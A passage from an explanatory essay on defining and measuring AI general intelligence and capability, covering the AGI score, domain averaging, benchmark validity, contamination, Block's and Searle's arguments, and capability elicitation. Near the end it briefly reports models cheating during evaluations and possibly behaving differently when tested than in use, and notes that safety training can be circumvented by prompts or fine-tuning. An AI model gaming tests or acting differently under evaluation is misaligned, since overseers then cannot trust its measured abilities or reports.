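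| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 gained most of its extra points in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experiences. Their weights stayed the same after training, so they did not learn from one conversation to the next.

Developers can partly work around this by giving a model a very long text to read at the start of each session, or a way to search old documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that long texts become impractical when a task takes weeks. But a model that keeps a file of notes could recall the shopping list, as a forgetful person could with a notebook. Whether the model should get the points depends on whether the rules allow notes. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 similarly depended on what the harness let a model remember.

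*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a broader version of this objection. The list of domains is fairly stable because it comes from an outside theory. But whoever applies the definition still has to decide how to adapt human tests to machines, what counts as memory, and how to weight and combine the domains.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but don't fix a set of questions, so graders can use the best tests available at the time. This makes the definition harder to game, because a company can't train a model on questions that nobody has written yet, but two graders could give the same model different scores. A score of 100% requires mastery of every domain, which the paper distinguishes from having a college degree, so a machine could match a typical graduate and still fall short of AGI on this scale.

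As of August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Scores for newer models would be useful, because people have since made stronger claims. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them named a definition or a test. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Somebody will have to keep scoring new models to test these forecasts.

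### Averaging the ten domains

The AGI score adds up ten domains worth 10 points each, which is the same as taking the arithmetic mean of ten percentages. An alternative is the geometric mean, where we multiply the ten percentages (as fractions) and take the tenth root. Three imaginary systems show the difference.

| System | Score in nine domains | Score in the tenth | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
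|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| B | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| C | 100% | 1% | 90.1% | 63% |

The arithmetic mean gives the same score to A, which is good at everything, and B, which may be unable to remember anything from yesterday, because B's zero takes only 10 points off a perfect score. The geometric mean gives B a score of zero, since a single zero makes the product zero. But it also puts B and C 63 points apart, even though they are almost identical.

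Hendrycks and colleagues recognize the problem with their total score. They describe a system with an AGI score of 90% and a zero for memory storage, compare its condition to amnesia, and recommend publishing every domain score along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this doesn't go far enough. On Fourati's view, general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, because the weakest part of a complex system can limit the whole. Fourati therefore uses a family of averages:

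M<sub>p</sub> = ((s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + s<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>10</sub><sup>p</sup>) / 10)<sup>1/p</sup>

The domain scores are s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>10</sub>, and p sets how far strong domains can make up for weak ones. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. At −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes weak domains more than either. Fourati calculates the result for values of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results.

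For GPT-5, M<sub>p</sub> is 58% when p is 1 (one percentage point above the published total), 50% when p is 0.5, 16% when p is 0, and about zero when p is −0.5 or −1. GPT-5's overall score is 24%, and GPT-4's is 7%.

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be zero. It comes out at 16% because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth to keep the calculation from breaking down. Replacing zeros with 1% instead would raise the geometric mean to about 39% and the overall score from 24% to about 36%. Few memory tests could distinguish an ability of 1% from one of a millionth, so the 24% is far less exact than it looks.

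Scores also depend on how finely we divide the abilities. GPT-5 scored 60% for auditory processing, with full marks for recognising speech and none for rhythm or musical judgement. When Fourati takes a geometric mean within that domain, the 60% falls to almost nothing, and the same method lowers on-the-spot reasoning from 70% to 19%. If we divided the domains into enough small skills, almost everyone would score zero on at least one.

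Fourati offers some outside support for the lower score: GPT-5 Pro, a more powerful version of the model, scored about 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. But ARC-AGI-2 doesn't test hearing or long-term memory, so the match may well be a coincidence. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think later scored 84.6% on the same puzzles, and newer models have done even better. A model can evidently get close to a perfect score on them without anyone having shown that its abilities are balanced.

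Human beings are a good test of the stricter averages. A profoundly deaf person with full marks in the other nine domains would have an arithmetic mean of 90% and a geometric mean of zero, yet nobody would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence. A person who could form no new memories would be much more limited but would get the same two averages, so the ten domain scores are more useful than any average of them.

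### General factors in people and machines

The theory behind the ten domains describes how abilities vary among people. Psychologists usually study this with a latent factor model, which explains many test scores by a few quantities that nobody can observe directly. With a single factor, the model for each test is:

score = L × f + e

The factor, f, is a person's level of the hidden ability. The loading, L, is how strongly the test depends on that ability, and e is everything else that affects the score, such as luck or a confusing question. Suppose all the scores and the factor are on a standard scale, and two tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8. If the tests have nothing else in common, their correlation should be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Researchers work backwards from the correlations to find the factors and loadings that would best explain them.

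Suppose we give many models two mathematics tests and two history tests. If the correlations are 0.8 within each subject and 0.2 between subjects, we have good evidence for separate abilities in mathematics and history. If every correlation is 0.8, one general factor explains them all, and the scores are no evidence of a separate mathematical ability. *AI Cartography* (2026) notes that many leaderboards implicitly rely on the opposite assumption, that each benchmark measures its own ability and the correlations are zero.

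People's scores on different ability tests are nearly all positively correlated, and psychologists call the general factor *g*. Language models show a similar pattern. Kearns describes a 2024 study in which David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that one factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in 591 models' scores. They called it "Artificial General Ability". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a figure of 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. The same paper found almost no correlation (0.04) between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. MMLU-Pro was not one of the five benchmarks, and including it might have lowered the 90% figure. However, the paper accepted correlations from as few as five models, so the 0.04 may not be reliable.

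#### What the factor might be

A general factor need not be general intelligence. If we tested children aged 5 to 16 on reading, arithmetic and running, the older children would tend to do better at all three, so we would find a strong general factor that mostly reflected age. Differences in size could similarly produce a general factor among language models, since larger models tend to do better at most things.

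Kearns tested this idea on 4,395 models from a public leaderboard, using their scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and reasoning puzzles. A conventional analysis produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation shared by the tasks. This factor was related to each model's number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), and Kearns concluded that it was a proxy for model size.

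Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model", in which a system's size influences its capabilities, and its capabilities influence its scores along an S-shaped curve. As capabilities increase, scores rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. In this model, three large factors replaced the dominant one, explaining 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first was strongest on simple tasks such as counting objects, the second on tasks that call for a feel for language, such as spotting sarcasm, and the third on tasks that involve keeping track of changes over several steps.

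The evidence that the general factor is only model size is weaker than it sounds. Size accounted for less than half (47%) of the variation in the dominant factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so models that were good at one task still tended to be good at others. Most tellingly, a version of the analysis with the S-shaped curve but without size gave nearly the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

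Including size did improve the model on measures that reward a good fit and penalise complexity. Kearns also tested how well each method predicted scores on a task left out of the analysis. The structured model's average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant. These results suggest that a general factor may have an ordinary explanation, such as size. The right list of machine abilities is still an open question.

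A more basic limit of a general factor is that factor analysis works only on differences between systems. If every model scores zero for long-term memory storage, memory won't appear in any factor. A group of models could therefore have a very strong general factor while all of them lack an ability that every healthy adult has. Testers could save time by using a few benchmarks to predict scores on the others, but the factor would not show that the models are general in the sense AGI requires.

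#### Whether the human groupings fit

Ilić and Gignac first sorted their benchmarks into the abilities of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but the data did not fit that grouping acceptably. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *CogBattery*, using tests taken more directly from psychology. They gave 54 models text versions of 13 standard experiments and compared the results with human data from the original studies. Grouping the tasks by the abilities that psychologists associate with them did not predict scores reliably better than using random groups of the same size.

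The models also made different mistakes from people. In an n-back task, a participant sees a series of items and responds whenever one matches the item a fixed number of steps earlier. Some items are lures, such as one that matches the item two steps back when the target is three steps back. Like people, the models responded to lures more often than to control items, but they also gave far more false alarms than people did on ordinary items. A researcher who checked only for the lure effect could have concluded that the models' memory worked like ours.

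These results make individual items in the AGI score harder to interpret. When a person repeats a list of numbers backwards, psychologists can draw conclusions about working memory because decades of data connect this task with many others. We don't yet have the same grounds for a language model, and Kearns argues that we can't simply apply theories of human ability to machines.

The definition can still serve as a checklist. If a well-educated adult can remember last week's conversation and a model can't, that is a real gap, however the model's abilities are organised. But we can't use the checklist to predict how a model will do on other tasks without evidence about how scores on different tasks correlate in machines.

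### A review of 445 benchmarks

Most AI benchmarks were never human ability tests, and computer scientists usually design them. Bean and colleagues examined how well these designers support their claims. They used keywords and a language model to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then chose 445 papers, each with a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each paper.

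The reviewers found that 78.2% of the papers defined what their benchmark measured. They judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the concept, such as "harmlessness", had many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a widely agreed definition. A benchmark with a contested definition can still be useful, and is better than one with no definition, because readers can see what the designers meant and argue with it.

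Of the papers, 53.4% offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

That last figure is hard to excuse, because the calculation is easy and can change the conclusion. Suppose one model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and another answers 84. If the two models' mistakes are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the second model's lead runs from about −7 to +15 percentage points. The test is too short to show which model is better, but a leaderboard would still rank the second one higher.

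The review's own figures are also approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many of the questions called for judgement, such as whether a definition is contested, and experts often disagreed.

The sample ends in 2024, and testing has changed since then. Many of the reviewed benchmarks used questions with a single correct answer, and 81.3% used exact matching for at least some of their scoring. Some of the best-known newer tests require a model to act over many steps. ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar games, and time-horizon tests use tasks that take skilled people hours. Some comparisons with people have also become more careful, as in CogBattery, and several papers from 2026 analyze collections of benchmarks to find what the benchmarks have in common.

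These are examples of better practice, and they don't show that the average benchmark has improved. Long tasks also cost much more to run than multiple-choice questions, so testers tend to use fewer of them, which makes the results less certain.

### Test questions in the training data

Even a well-designed benchmark can give misleading scores if the model's training data included the questions, a problem researchers call contamination. Much of a language model's training text comes from the internet, where people post test questions and discuss the answers.

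Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and a model can solve half of such problems when it hasn't seen them before. If its training data included 60 of the questions with their answers and it memorised them all, it gets those 60 right and half of the other 140, for a total of 130. Its score is 65% when it should be 50%. Another model with the same ability, but with none of the questions in its training data, would score 15 points lower.

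Benchmark designers often make the problem worse by reusing old material. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused data from existing benchmarks, and many drew on human exams. Older and more popular material is more likely to have ended up in training data.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions or using similar new ones. In the example above, 200 new questions of equal difficulty would bring the score down to around 50% and reveal the problem. A drop after rewording is harder to interpret, because a model may have memorised the original wording or may simply be sensitive to small changes. Either would make the original score less trustworthy, but only memorisation is contamination. Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores considerably.

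Designers can also keep the questions secret, as ARC Prize does. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the questions for mistakes, and it doesn't stop a developer from training a model on similar problems, as may have happened with the first two versions of ARC.

Kearns suggests that combining many benchmarks can reduce the effect of errors in any one of them. This works for independent errors, such as a wrong answer in one answer key, but much less well for contamination. If a developer trains a model on material resembling all the popular mathematics benchmarks, its scores on them will rise together, and the increase may well appear in a factor analysis as mathematical ability.

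A model's score on competition problems may partly measure mathematical ability. Students practise on past papers, and we don't usually say that they have cheated. Whether practice makes a model's score less valid depends on the claim being tested. Practising on similar problems is a legitimate way to learn to solve competition problems, so the score can still support the claim that the model can solve them, provided the test questions are new. But the same practice undermines the evidence that the model can reason about unfamiliar problems, because the problems are no longer unfamiliar.

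## Philosophical objections to inferring intelligence from behaviour

The imitation game, the ARC puzzles and the AGI score all rely on inferring intelligence from what a system does. Some philosophers think this inference can fail even when the test is good and the system passes it legitimately. Other critics doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, or that anyone can define it without relying on their own values.

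### Block's lookup table

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that could hold an hour's typed conversation without any thought. Its programmers first write out every conversation that two parties could type in an hour, and keep those in which one party's replies are all sensible. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence from it. After each further sentence from the interrogator, the machine repeats the process with the stored conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far.

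The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever an interrogator types.
2. The lookup machine has this capacity, for conversations of up to an hour.
3. The lookup machine is not intelligent, because its programmers thought of every reply in advance.
4. Intelligence is therefore more than this capacity, and depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

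Block supports the third premise with a story about Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we know this, we can't infer anything about Jones's intelligence from the games.

Block allows that a machine could be intelligent without thinking as people do. Martians who processed information quite differently could be intelligent, and so could a machine built to learn and solve problems for itself. Block wrote that the machine in his example has "the intelligence of a toaster" because of how it produces its behaviour, and his argument rules out only some ways of producing behaviour.

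#### How big the table would be

Block's answer to the objection that nobody could build such a machine is that it only has to be logically possible. The first premise is a claim about what intelligence is, so an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute it. Block roughly estimated the number of possible hour-long conversations at 10<sup>1500</sup>, far more than the number of particles in the universe, by assuming 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour.

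In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepted that reply but argued that passing the Turing test can still be very strong evidence of more than memorisation.

Suppose a system could reply sensibly in at most half of all possible conversations. The chance that it would do so in more than 75 out of 100 conversations chosen at random is less than about 1 in 500. For more than 750 out of 1,000, the chance is less than about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup>. A system that does this well can almost certainly handle a large share of all possible conversations, including those that nobody has tried.

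The second part is about storage. English carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of possible conversations and the size of the table. Shieber estimated that the universe could store no more than 10<sup>200</sup> bits. A table that big could cover conversations of only about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. Even if the universe could hold 10<sup>1200</sup> bits, the table could cover only about 800 words.

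Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, further reduced the limit on conversation length, to about 27 seconds, by allowing for the time signals take to cross the table. A table the size of the universe would be useless in conversation because signals would take billions of years to cross it. For a machine with a radius of one mile that stores a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, the limit is 5.6 seconds, or about 19 words.

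A language model with a trillion 16-bit parameters holds about 2<sup>44</sup> bits. By the same calculation, that is enough for a complete table of conversations about nine words long. A model of this size that can talk sensibly about anything for an hour therefore can't be looking up its replies in a complete table, as Block's machine does.

A machine that passes a Turing test could still rely heavily on memorised material. Block suggested that a program combining a fairly small table of stored replies with some of the chatbot ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most people. Shieber's calculation also assumes that interrogators draw on the full range of possible conversations. Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk, which a much smaller table could cover. A pass is strong evidence against memorisation only if the questions are hard to anticipate.

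Block and Shieber can both be right. Block showed that a system could in principle pass a conversation test without being intelligent, and Shieber showed that a complete lookup table could not realistically explain a pass.

### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argued more broadly that running a program, whatever the program, could not be enough for understanding. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle matches the shapes of the characters against the rules and passes back the characters they specify. The rules are so good that the answers read like a native speaker's, but Searle has no idea what any of them mean.

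The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning in three steps, where "strong AI" is Searle's name for the view under attack:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Strong AI is therefore false.

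The most common response to Searle's Chinese room argument is the systems reply, which Block was among the first to make. On this view, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the notes. A part can lack an ability that the whole has, just as no single brain cell understands English. Searle answered that a person could memorise the rules, do all the work mentally and leave the room, and that this person would then be the whole system but still wouldn't understand Chinese.

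Defenders of the reply say that there would then be two minds in one head. The philosopher David Cole points out that if someone asked in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers would not be about Searle. They would describe somebody with other memories and opinions. If there is any understanding of Chinese, it may belong to that other mind, and Searle's ignorance doesn't show that no such mind exists. This seems to me<br>

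 enough to block Searle's proof, although it does not show that any program understands anything.

Supporters of the robot reply concede that a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is, and propose giving it cameras and arms so that it can learn as a child does. Searle answered by imagining the room inside the robot. Some of the incoming symbols now come from a camera and some of the outgoing ones move an arm, but the person inside sees only more symbols. Supporters of the reply think that a word gets its meaning partly from its causal links to things in the world. If so, the robot's words could have meaning even though the person inside doesn't know about those links.

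Whether or not Searle is right that the room understands no Chinese, he grants that its answers are "absolutely indistinguishable from those of native Chinese speakers". He also had no objection to using computers as tools for studying the mind. Suppose the slips of paper carry a hospital's source code instead of Chinese questions, and the rules are good enough to produce a working attack. The hospital loses its patient records whether or not anything in the room understands code. Likewise, a computer-checked proof by an AI is correct whether or not the AI understands it.

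The argument therefore matters for claims about a machine's inner life, such as whether it has conscious experiences, but not for claims about capability or about risks that depend only on behaviour.

### Intelligence may not be one quantity

Ranking two systems with different strengths, such as models that find flaws in different kinds of program, requires deciding how much each strength counts. If no way of weighting them is uniquely correct, the two systems have no ranking.

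Some pairs of systems can still be ranked without weights. If system A is at least as good as system B at everything and better at something, A ranks higher however we weigh the abilities. This is called dominance, and it becomes rarer as the list of abilities grows. If two systems were evenly matched and their strengths were unrelated, there would be only a 1 in 512 chance that one would beat the other on all of ten abilities. Real abilities tend to rise together, so dominance is more common than that.

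GPT-6 Astra's results show how uneven a leading model can be. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) lists its scores as 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on complex professional tasks and 41.4% on office processes. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the tests differ in difficulty. But an office worker who could solve none of the mathematics problems might well handle the office processes better than the model, in which case neither would be better at both.

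The best reply appeals to the general factor in models' scores. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart point out in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that this factor may not reflect a single underlying cause, but we can still use it as shorthand for the correlations between scores. It is useful for comparing a weak model with a strong one, but not for ranking two systems with opposite strengths.

Models may reach human level at different tasks in different years, so "human-level" is a poor name for a single point. Suppose a series of models reaches the median adult's level in mathematics in 2024, in office work in 2027 and in housework in 2032. We could date human-level AI to any of those years. By 2032 the models would probably be far better than people at mathematics, so there might never be a time when they were roughly equal to people in every area.

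"Superintelligence" can be easier to define than "human-level" intelligence. If it means outperforming the best people at every task on a stated list, there is no need to decide how much each task counts. If it just means "much more intelligent than us", the tasks have to be weighted, as they do for "human-level". An argument for catastrophe that switches between two senses of "intelligence" may also depend on a stronger claim than its evidence supports.

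### Tests with human yardsticks

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, how well someone does on a particular occasion. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a knowledgeable student may fail because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence for machines as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers readily question whether a model's successes show competence, but too often assume that its failures show a lack of it.

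A failure shows that a model lacks an ability only if nothing else caused the failure. Tests designed for people often make extra demands that people hardly notice. For example, researchers can test a model's grammar by asking it which of two sentences is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They can also measure which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Models often do better on the second test, because they don't also have to answer a question about grammar.

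*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar problem with false-belief tests, which check whether someone understands that another person can be mistaken.

According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model that cannot answer in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one.

Comparisons with people can also be unfair when the people get more preparation than the models. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no examples. When the psychologist Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

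Millière and Rathkopf also criticise the opposite practice of dismissing a model's success because it used an unfamiliar method. A model that has learned a general way to add numbers is competent at addition, even if no person adds that way. But they agree with Block about tables. A model that had only memorised a huge list of sums would not be competent, because it would fail on sums outside the list.

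One might object that people are the only clear example of intelligence that uses language, so human ability is the only standard we have. Millière and Rathkopf accept human ability as a starting point for research but not as a requirement, because whether a machine has an ability should depend on evidence and not on its resemblance to us.

Defining competence as success under ideal conditions lets a model's defenders blame any failure on the conditions. Researchers can test such an explanation by identifying the supposed obstacle and removing it. For example, models did worse on letter puzzles when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models couldn't reason by analogy, while others blamed the models' poor counting. Researchers can test the second explanation by giving the models a tool that counts for them. If the models still fail, the critics have a stronger case.

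### Values in definitions of AGI

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates behaviour. Health is another example. Anyone who defines AGI has to choose which tasks count, and that choice depends on what they think is worth doing. People who agree on every test result can therefore still disagree about whether a system is AGI because they have different values.

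OpenAI's definition of AGI counts "economically valuable work", which leaves out a parent's unpaid care for a child. The entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. "Levels of AGI" leaves out physical tasks, although success at them is no harder to define. Legg and Hutter's formula mentions no human tasks, but somebody still has to choose the reference machine, and that choice determines which environments are weighted most heavily.

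Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, warn of an "illusion of consensus", in which people use the same word and assume they share a goal. They list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning alone, including the variety of tasks a system can do and its performance on data it has not seen before. They recommend that researchers pursue several specific goals instead of AGI.

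The best reply is that a definition can depend on values and still be testable. Governments disagree about where to draw a poverty line, but once they have drawn it, the number of people below it is a matter of fact. Whether a system counts as AGI is also a matter of fact if people state their definition before they see the results.

In practice, the meaning of "AGI" often shifts. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology press, describes a September briefing at which OpenAI's Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. When one of them asked whether this was an official declaration, Brockman replied that AGI was no longer tied to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a concept about the company's mission. A fixed term had replaced the clause in that agreement that depended on AGI, so both companies had lost one reason to define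 the word precisely.

Sceptics can also shift the meaning of "intelligence" by demanding a harder test each time a machine passes one. This is reasonable if the old test turned out to measure the wrong thing, as chess did, but a machine passing a test is not in itself a reason to replace it.

#### Two answers from 2026

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues answer yes. They conclude that, by reasonable standards, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They reach this view partly by trying to avoid anthropocentric bias.

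The article in Huxiu answers no, even for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released seven months later. It reports that the model can work alone on tasks of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only on tasks of about 70 minutes at an 80% success rate. This evidence is relevant, but to compare the model with people we would also need to know how often skilled people fail at 12-hour tasks.

The article also argues that if a system had really reached AGI, the dispute would be over. This argument is weaker, because people who agree about everything a model can do may still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

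### Which objections reach claims about capability

| Objection | Effect on claims about intelligence | Effect on claims about capability |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | A pass is evidence of intelligence, not proof | A success stands, but may not extend to new tasks |
| Chinese room | If sound, no program is enough for understanding | None |
| No single scale | Many overall rankings have no answer | None for a single task |
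| Human yardsticks | Both passes and failures may mislead | Failures may understate what a model can do |
| Values in definitions | No definition of AGI is neutral | Values affect which tasks people test, not the results |

The claim that a model can find serious flaws in widely used software can be tested despite the five objections. If the model finds one that was previously unknown, and the program's maintainers confirm it, the model has succeeded, whether or not it understands the code and however its skill compares with a poet's.

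Block's argument matters when we extend the claim to other software. A system that worked from a stored list of attacks might succeed on every program in a test but fail once the maintainers rewrote the code. Testers who want to know how far a success will generalise therefore need to try the model on new programs, and it helps to know how the model found the flaw.

The objection to judging machines by tests designed for people matters most when a model fails one. A model that fails a hacking exam written for people may know how to break into a system but be unable to use the exam's software. If testers take that failure to mean the model lacks the ability, they will underestimate what it could do for an attacker who gives it better tools.

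## Capability: what tests can and cannot show

To say that a model has an ability it failed to show in a test, we need to define what having an ability means. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried.

### Reliable success when the model tries

Philosophers have analysed human abilities in a similar way since the early twentieth century. Under this "conditional analysis", you have the ability to swim if you would swim when you decided to, so you have it even while sitting at a desk.

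A language model may not try to do things in the way people do, so Harding and Sharadin use a less demanding definition, under which a model tries to add two numbers if adding is the best explanation of its output. One way to check this is to reword the question or change its numbers. If the answer changes when "What is 23 + 34?" becomes "What is 24 + 34?" but not when it becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?", the model is probably adding. A model instructed to answer 57 to everything would get the original question right, but it would also answer 57 to "What is 24 + 34?"

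By their full definition, a model can do X if there is some set of conditions under which it reliably succeeds across many examples of X whenever it tries. The conditions include the prompt, the settings and any tools.

The word "reliably" rules out luck. A program that picks every word at random will eventually answer any question correctly, but it can't do anything of interest. Allowing any set of conditions means that a model can still count as capable if it fails because of a bad prompt.

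Requiring that the model be trying excludes successes that come about in some other way. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries perfectly because he has seen them all before with their labels. He can recognise those vases, but he may be unable to detect a new forgery. Similarly, BERT, an early language model, scored highly on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell when researchers wrote examples in which this shortcut gives the wrong answer.

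To apply the definition, testers run the model on many examples under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs where it wasn't trying, and measure how often it succeeded in the rest. Suppose a model refuses 990 out of 1,000 requests to write a phishing email and writes 10 convincing ones. Its propensity to comply is 1%, but it succeeded every time it tried. Ten successes in ten attempts give 95% confidence that its success rate when it tries is above about 74%, as long as those ten requests were no easier than the others.

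Safety training often changes how frequently a model attempts a task but has little effect on its chance of success when it tries. Harding and Sharadin think that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, mostly works this way. Clever prompts can get around the effects of this training, and a little further training can undo them.

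The definition is harder to defend if safety training works perfectly. Suppose no prompt could ever get the model to attempt a phishing email. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most of us would say that it could no longer write one. People raise the same problem, since someone might dance well and yet freeze whenever they try to. Harding and Sharadin mention that the definition could be limited to actions that the model has some real chance of taking. The problem matters little to testers in practice, because they could never confirm that no prompt works.

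### Three hard cases

#### One success in a thousand attempts

Suppose a model finds a serious flaw in a certain program in 1 out of every 1,000 attempts. By the definition, which requires reliable success, it can't do the task. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training affects reasoning, similarly counts a task as feasible for a model only if the probability of success is above a set threshold, which excludes lucky guesses.

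But an attacker needs only one attempt to work. If attempts are cheap and a computer can tell when one has succeeded, the attacker can run the model 5,000 times and have a 99.3% chance of finding the flaw at least once. At $10 an attempt, that would cost $50,000.

The same success rate is much less useful when successes are hard to recognise. A model that gives the right diagnosis once in a thousand tries is no use to a doctor, who can't tell which answer was right. Harding and Sharadin accept that the reliability we should require depends on the ability, and that for some harmful abilities a single success may be worrying.

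Testers could easily miss such an ability. If they stopped after 100 attempts, they would have a 90% chance of seeing no successes.

A success rate of 1 in 1,000 across many programs could also mean that the model always succeeds on one program in a thousand and never on the rest. More attempts at the other programs would then waste money. Testers can check this by repeating the attempt on a program where the model has succeeded.

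#### Success only with special tools

GPT-5.6 did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 games once OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning. Harding and Sharadin treat the software around a model as part of the test conditions, so on their view GPT-5.6 was just as capable before the change.

This seems right for a memory or a notepad, but less convincing when the tool does the job itself. If a model passes every chess position to a chess program and repeats the program's move, the two together play superb chess, but the model has shown only that it can recognize when to use the program. Harding and Sharadin suggest that once the surrounding software becomes complex enough, we should treat the whole system as a new model.

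Describing the tested system precisely is often better than arguing about which parts of it count as the model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what a description should include: the model's name and version, any extra training, how testers accessed it, its settings, its tools and its computing budget. People can then agree on what succeeded, even if they disagree about whether to credit the model.

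Software around a model can also remove an ability from the product. If a company's filter caught every phishing email before a user saw it, the product could not deliver such emails even though the model could write them. A test with the filter on is evidence about what the product can do, and the filter has to be off to test the model alone.

#### Success only after extra training

Extra training changes the numbers inside a model, so Harding and Sharadin regard the result as a different model, whose successes are not, strictly speaking, successes of the original.

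Tests run after extra training can still be good evidence about the original model. If 50 examples and an hour of computing make a model good at finding flaws in browsers, it probably had most of the ability already, because 50 examples are too few to teach that much about browsers. If it takes five million examples and half as much computing as the original training, the model probably learned the skill from the examples. Harding and Sharadin suggest using the amount of extra training to measure how hard an ability is to bring out.

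This matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then do the extra training. A tester who wants to know what other people could do with such a model should do some of that training as part of the test.

### Why tests give lower bounds

A model has a capability if it succeeds reliably under *some* set of conditions, and testers can try only a few. One good prompt is enough to show that the model can do a task, but a model that fails with twenty prompts might still succeed with another. Test results are therefore lower bounds on capability, and better elicitation (through improved prompts, tools or extra training) may raise them.

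Even a lower bound on a model's ability can be too high if testers report only the result from their best prompt. Suppose they try 20 prompts on 10 tasks each, and the model's true success rate is 30% with every prompt. There is a 62% chance that the best prompt will score 60% or more by luck, which is at least twice the true rate. Testers can avoid this error by choosing a prompt on one set of tasks and measuring the success rate on another.

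Test results also overstate a model's ability when evaluators count cheating as success. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning during tests, and its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) mentions many cases of cheating. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested than when they are in use, in which case test results could either overstate or understate what they can do.

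#### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

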